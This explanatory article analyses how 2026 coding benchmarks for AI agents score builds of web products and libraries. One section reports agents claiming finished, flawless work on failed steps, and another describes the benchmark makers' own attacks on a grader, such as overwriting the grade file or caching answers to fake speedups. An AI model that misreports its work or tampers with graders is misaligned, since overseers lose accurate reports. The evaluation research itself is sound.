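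*Claude Opus 4.5 Hits 100% on SvelteBench*, a developer's blog post, reports that the model passed all nine of the benchmark's tests, including one described in the benchmark's notes as having "known correctness issues". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40% on that test. Opus 4.5 may have been better at Svelte, or only better at producing code that a faulty test would accept.

Dozens of models now score 100%, so the benchmark can't rank them or show that they are equally good. If the nine tests were a random sample of similar tasks, a model that failed a share p of such tasks would still pass all nine with probability (1 − p)⁹. That probability is 5% when p is 28%, so a model with a perfect score might still fail more than a quarter of similar tasks. For the 50 applications in Vibe Code Bench, the same calculation gives a p of about 6%. A model that scored 100% there might still build a faulty application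 about once in every 17 attempts, before counting any faults that the tests don't look for.

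## What do harder building tests show?

Benchmark makers can make tests harder for the leading models by giving no credit for an incomplete product, adding requests after the first version, or asking for a much larger program. Models score lower on most of these tests than on Vibe Code Bench, partly because the scoring is stricter. Scores on the harder tests are rising at very different rates.

### Seventeen products without partial credit

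*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), Replit's successor to the first ViBench, has an agent build 17 web products that resemble widely used software. The agent builds each product through a series of feature requests, about 14 per product and 241 in total. Grading starts only after the last request, when a browser agent runs an average of 32 test plans per product, or 544 in total. A build must pass every plan to get any credit.

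Of the nine models, the three strongest passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of their builds. No open-weight model delivered one. Open-weight models can still meet a strict rule on a smaller job. In *ProductWebBench* (2026), Kimi K3 built an administrator's dashboard on top of an existing template in nine stages. It finished every stage within the 12-turn limit, and the dashboard passed all 19 final checks.

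The all-or-nothing rule makes sense for a customer who needs the whole product, because an online shop that can't take payments is useless even if everything else works. But the rule would also reject a shop for one broken sorting option. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *NL2Repo-Pro* that a single pass-or-fail verdict on a whole task doesn't show how much of a program works, while the share of tests passed can overstate it.

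### From plans to products

If a product has n test plans and each passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them pass is

P = pⁿ

With 32 plans and a 98% chance for each, P is 0.98³², or about 52%.

| Plans passed | Complete products, with 32 plans each |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Under this rule, completing more plans raises the score much more for a strong model than for a weak one. Going from 80% to 90% of plans adds only three percentage points to the share of complete products, while going from 98% to 99% adds 20.

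This helps explain the steepest rise that Catasta reports. Over three releases of one model family, pass@1 on the eight public products (the other nine are held out) rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. According to the table, the share of plans passed would have to rise from about 90% to 98% to produce such an increase. That is fast progress, since the share of failed plans would fall by a factor of five, but a score that counted plans would rise by only eight points.

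As on Vibe Code Bench, a stricter rule also magnifies grading mistakes. An evaluator that wrongly failed one working plan in 100 would reject 28% of flawless products. Replit has a practical reason to avoid such mistakes because it uses the benchmark to choose models for its own platform. Catasta reports validating the grading protocol to keep the strict score reliable. If the evaluator's errors are random, the 65% result suggests that it wrongly fails at most about 1.3% of working plans.

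### Why 65% is more than 52%

If one model achieved both top figures, it completed more products than we would expect if failures were independent. The most likely reason is that failures cluster. When one fault makes several plans fail in the same build, more of the other builds have no failures.

A model that passes 98% of plans can complete anywhere from 36% to 98% of its builds, depending on how its failures cluster. It fails an average of 0.64 plans per build. If the failures were independent, 48% of builds would have at least one, and those builds would average about 1.3 failures each. If 65% of builds are complete, the other 35% average about 1.8 failures each.

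Vibe Code Bench provides evidence of the same pattern. In March 2026, the top five models averaged 55.6%, and every application had at least six workflows. If workflows failed independently, fewer than 3% of the applications would have been perfect, but 8.8% were.

The 65% may have less interesting explanations. The 98% is rounded, and 98.5% would give 62%. The products may also have very different numbers of plans. If half had 16 and half had 48, the expected share of complete products would be 55%. Chance could also matter, because each product may have been attempted only a few times. The 3% and 53% would fit 1 and 17 successes in 32 builds, or four attempts at each public product. With four attempts at each of the 17 products, the standard error of the 65% would be between about 6 and 12 points, depending on how much the products differ in difficulty.

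An all-or-nothing rule would lower scores on Vibe Code Bench too. Applications in its test set average about 9.5 workflows. A model that passed each workflow 93.8% of the time, independently, would build a perfect application only 55% of the time. If failures were clustered in the same applications, the share would be higher, perhaps not far from the best result on ViBench 2.0. So we can't conclude from the gap between 93.8% and 65% that the leading models do much worse when requests arrive one after another.

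### Twelve copies of subscription products

SWE-Marathon is a set of 20 long programming tasks, such as reproducing a software library or speeding up an algorithm. Five of them require building a copy of a commercial web product. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made data and tests, extended this part of the benchmark. In *SWE-Marathon-Ext*, Chauhan, Varia and colleagues (2026) had eight models build copies of products that businesses usually pay for by subscription, including the appointment calendar Calendly and the shop builder Shopify. Each model attempted all 12 tasks three times, for a total of 288 builds, all of which passed an audit that included checks for cheating.

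Half of each score comes from fixed tests that send requests directly to the server, and half from an AI agent that uses the product in a browser. The specification details how programs should address the server so that the fixed tests can work. Mercor's experts also wrote a reference solution for each product. They accepted a task only if its reference solution scored 100% on both kinds of test in three separate runs, which rules out tests that no solution could pass.

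GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 74%. Five of the eight models also have scores on Vibe Code Bench:

| Model | Vibe Code Bench, version 1.1 | Mercor's products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 73% |
| Grok 4.5 | 69.0% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | 65% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.0% | 27% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 did about equally well on both, while Opus 4.8 scored 18 points lower on Mercor's products and GLM-5.2 scored 37 points lower. If the products were simply harder to build, all five models should have scored lower on them. The harness, which gave the agent a command line, may have suited some models better than others. The direct tests of the server don't explain Opus 4.8's lower score, because it passed more of those (71%) than of the browser tests (59%).

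The two kinds of test often gave different results for the same product. GPT-5.5's copy of HubSpot, a program for managing customers, passed about 85% of the direct tests but only 14% of the browser tests, because people couldn't reach many of its functions from the screen. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's products, by contrast, appeared to complete an action in the browser when the stored data was wrong or hadn't changed. A browser agent can catch this only if it looks for the data again later, as in the Zeeter test of publishing a post.

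### Two shoppers and one last item

Each of Mercor's tasks includes one difficult function that the product depends on, such as offering appointment times correctly across time zones. Models did much worse on these functions than on logins and workspaces. The Calendly copies passed 84% of the tests in their highest-scoring group but only 33% of the scheduling tests. For Shopify, the figures were 72% and 8%.

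Chauhan and colleagues compared the group of tests that models handled best with the group they handled worst, so some gap would have appeared even if all the groups were equally hard. That comparison alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as Shopify's.

In 22 of 24 Shopify copies, two shoppers could both buy the last item in stock by ordering at the same moment. Sixteen of the 24 Calendly copies let two people book the same appointment, and 18 offered appointments during the hour skipped when the clocks go forward. In 23 of 24 copies of Notion, a program for notes and databases, the server accepted invalid input such as a malformed date. Eighteen of 24 copies of the design tool Figma let users open other people's private workspaces.

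A shop owner trying out the product alone probably wouldn't notice any of this. The evaluator in the Zeeter tests also uses one account at a time, so it can't test what happens when two people click "Buy" at once. A model could therefore improve a great deal on such tests without learning to prevent double bookings.

### Requests that break earlier work

Small failure rates add up when an agent keeps extending a program. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents carried out chains of 20 programming requests and failed 3% to 6% of them. At a constant failure rate of 3%, the chance of completing all 20 without a failure is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, and at 6% it is 29%. These figures match the agents' scores on the study's strict measure, which requires every request to succeed at once and no working feature to break later.

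In 23% to 43% of attempts, agents broke a previously passing test while handling a later request. They eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the failing tests. With these repairs counted, the share of chains that worked at the end was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than under the strict measure. ViBench 2.0 grades only the finished product, so it credits such repairs.

Faults that the agent left in the program made further work harder. The same request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on a program the agent had already broken than on the developers' own version. Because the request was the same in both cases, hard requests at the end of a chain can't explain the difference.

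### Sixty-nine projects of up to 60 hours

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses much larger individual requests. Its benchmark has 69 tasks with 574 steps in total. Each step has a time limit of two to four hours, which adds up to between 10 and 60 hours per task. As in SlopCodeBench, the agent continues from its own code, and a task counts as solved only if every step passes.

In one task, the agent writes a Java program that runs code written in Lua, a small programming language. The program must first support Lua 5.1, then each later version up to 5.5. Version 5.3 treats whole numbers as a separate type, which changes the results of some calculations, so the agent has to update those results without affecting anything else. Another task moves an existing web application through successive releases of Ruby on Rails. Most of the projects are not web applications, however, and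 include databases, network software and cryptography.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, solving the whole task in 18.5% of its attempts. The 95% interval runs from 11.6% to 25.7%, so its lead over Claude Fable 5.1, at 17.8%, could be due to chance. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks went unsolved by all nine models.

Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the individual steps, and its successes clustered far more than they would if the steps were independent. With independent steps, the model would complete only about 1% of tasks with eight steps, the median length. Across all models, a step passed 70.2% of the time after a passed step and 14.1% after a failed one.

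Earlier errors probably cause some of this difference, as in the chains of 20 requests. But some projects are harder than others from start to finish, which would produce the same pattern even if errors never carried over. Zeng and colleagues propose to separate the two causes by starting each step from a correct solution to the previous steps, but have not yet run that experiment.

In the 18 optimization tasks, the agent must make a slow library faster without changing its output, and a step passes only if the gain exceeds that of the reference solution. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 45.8% of its attempts at these tasks. No model succeeded in more than 8.8% of its attempts at the 20 tasks that, like the Lua one, follow a program through successive versions.

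### Stopping with time to spare

The agents in Multi-step SWE rarely ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, and for six of the nine models, the median failed step used 24% to 37% of the available time. In just over half of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcomings. When Opus 5.5 made such a report, it was wrong 26% of the time, while Grok 4.7 was wrong 82% of the time.

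Zeng and colleagues found that agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one task, Fable 5.1 wrote software that calculates web page layouts. The software passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. The public tests included only 2 checks of that kind of element, while the hidden tests included 22. If an agent misreads the specification, its own tests will usually contain the same misreading.

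Successful attempts more often compared the program with an independent reference. In a task on TLS, which encrypts internet connections, Opus 5.5 built a standard set of tests from software available in its workspace and fixed the faults they revealed. Gemini 4 Argon tested its version against a single existing program and failed. A web application made from a short description often has no such reference, so an agent may have to rely on its own reading of the request.

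A grader that runs an agent's code also needs protection against code written to cheat. While developing the benchmark, Zeng and colleagues attacked their own tests. One attack used a background process to overwrite the file containing the grade. Another stored answers and reused them for repeated inputs, which made an encryption function look 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. They then added a defense against each attack that worked.

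### Larger programs, mostly without a screen

Other benchmarks use larger programs and test libraries and command-line tools, which don't require a browser agent. Each of the 104 tasks in NL2Repo-Bench gives the agent an empty folder and a document describing a Python library, then runs the original library's tests on the result. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), a team at Meta, report in *E2E-SWE* that early results on such tasks were close to zero. They tested 13 newer models. Claude Opus 5 fully solved 22.1% of the NL2Repo-Bench tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 19.2%, while most of the others solved about 10%.

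The low scores may come partly from the tests. The original programmers wrote them to maintain their own code, so the tests can depend on details that the document never mentions. Ding and colleagues' own benchmark, E2E-SWE, has new tests that check only behavior the specification covers. It has 186 tasks based on public projects with a median of about 7,400 lines of code, and a model solves a task only if it passes every test. The same 13 models solved between 11.7% and 67.7% of the tasks, and Opus 5 solved the most.

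Ding and colleagues had Opus 5 judge why attempts by four models had failed. It attributed failures at least partly to the task in 3.9% of all attempts, and removing those failures would have changed the verdict in only 2.2%. Opus 5 was one of the four models, so it judged some of its own failures.

Models may also remember the public projects they are rebuilding. For each of Fable 5, Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, there were 24 to 30 tasks out of 186 in which more than half of the model's code consisted of sequences that also appeared in the original. But Fable 5 did no better on those tasks than on the rest, and the other two did only 5 to 10 points better. Memory also doesn't easily explain why Fable 5 and Opus 5 stand out on NL2Repo-Bench, because Opus 4.8 reproduced about as much original code on E2E-SWE but was among the models that scored near 10% on NL2Repo-Bench.

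NL2Repo-Pro increases project size about tenfold. Its 150 tasks come from real libraries in five programming languages, with a median of 74,000 lines. The agent receives an overview showing which features depend on which, and a separate specification for each feature. It works without network access and never sees the original code.

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, replaces most of the specification with a working program. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that the agent can run the program and read its manual but can't see its code. The agent has six hours to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small utilities to the database program SQLite, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes. Four leading agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions trying out the original program, so a low score may reflect trouble finding out what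 it does as well as trouble writing the new one. Vetto, which makes its own set of 50 such tasks, found problems in ProgramBench's tasks, including duplicated tests and ways to cheat.

MirrorCode has a similar design. Models have evidently solved at least some of its tasks, since the 2026 paper on it by Adamczewski, Owen and colleagues is subtitled "AI can rebuild entire programs from behavior alone".

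### The same models on different tests

It is easiest to compare how fast scores rise on two benchmarks when both have results for the same two models. The table uses log-odds to account for the different starting scores.

| Models compared | E2E-SWE | Gain in log-odds | Vibe Code Bench | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 | 22.6% and 65.3% | 1.9 | 57.6% and 90.4% | 1.9 |
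| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.1% and 61.2% | 0.6 | 69.8% and 80.5% | 0.6 |

On this measure, scores on E2E-SWE rose as fast as scores on Vibe Code Bench, although E2E-SWE's tasks have no web pages and its harness was different. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two benchmarks give credit differently. Requiring every test to pass can exaggerate a gain even in log-odds. On ViBench 2.0, for example, the score under that rule rose from 3% to 53%, a gain of 3.6 in log-odds, while the share of plans passed rose from 90% to 98%, a gain of only 1.7.

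Scores on ProgramBench have recently risen faster. Opus 5 scored 3.0% and Opus 5.5 scored 18.5%, a gain of 2.0 in log-odds, although the two models scored nearly the same on Vibe Code Bench. On SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Astra did hardly better than GPT-5.5. Scores on the harder tests are therefore rising at different rates, and a model's progress on one test is a poor guide to its progress on another.

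Multi-step SWE and NL2Repo-Pro came out in November 2026, so it is too early to measure how fast scores on them rise. Scores could rise quickly even if the first ones are low. A model that passed 95% of the steps in Multi-step SWE would complete about two thirds of the eight-step tasks if its failures were independent, and probably more if they still clustered in the same tasks.
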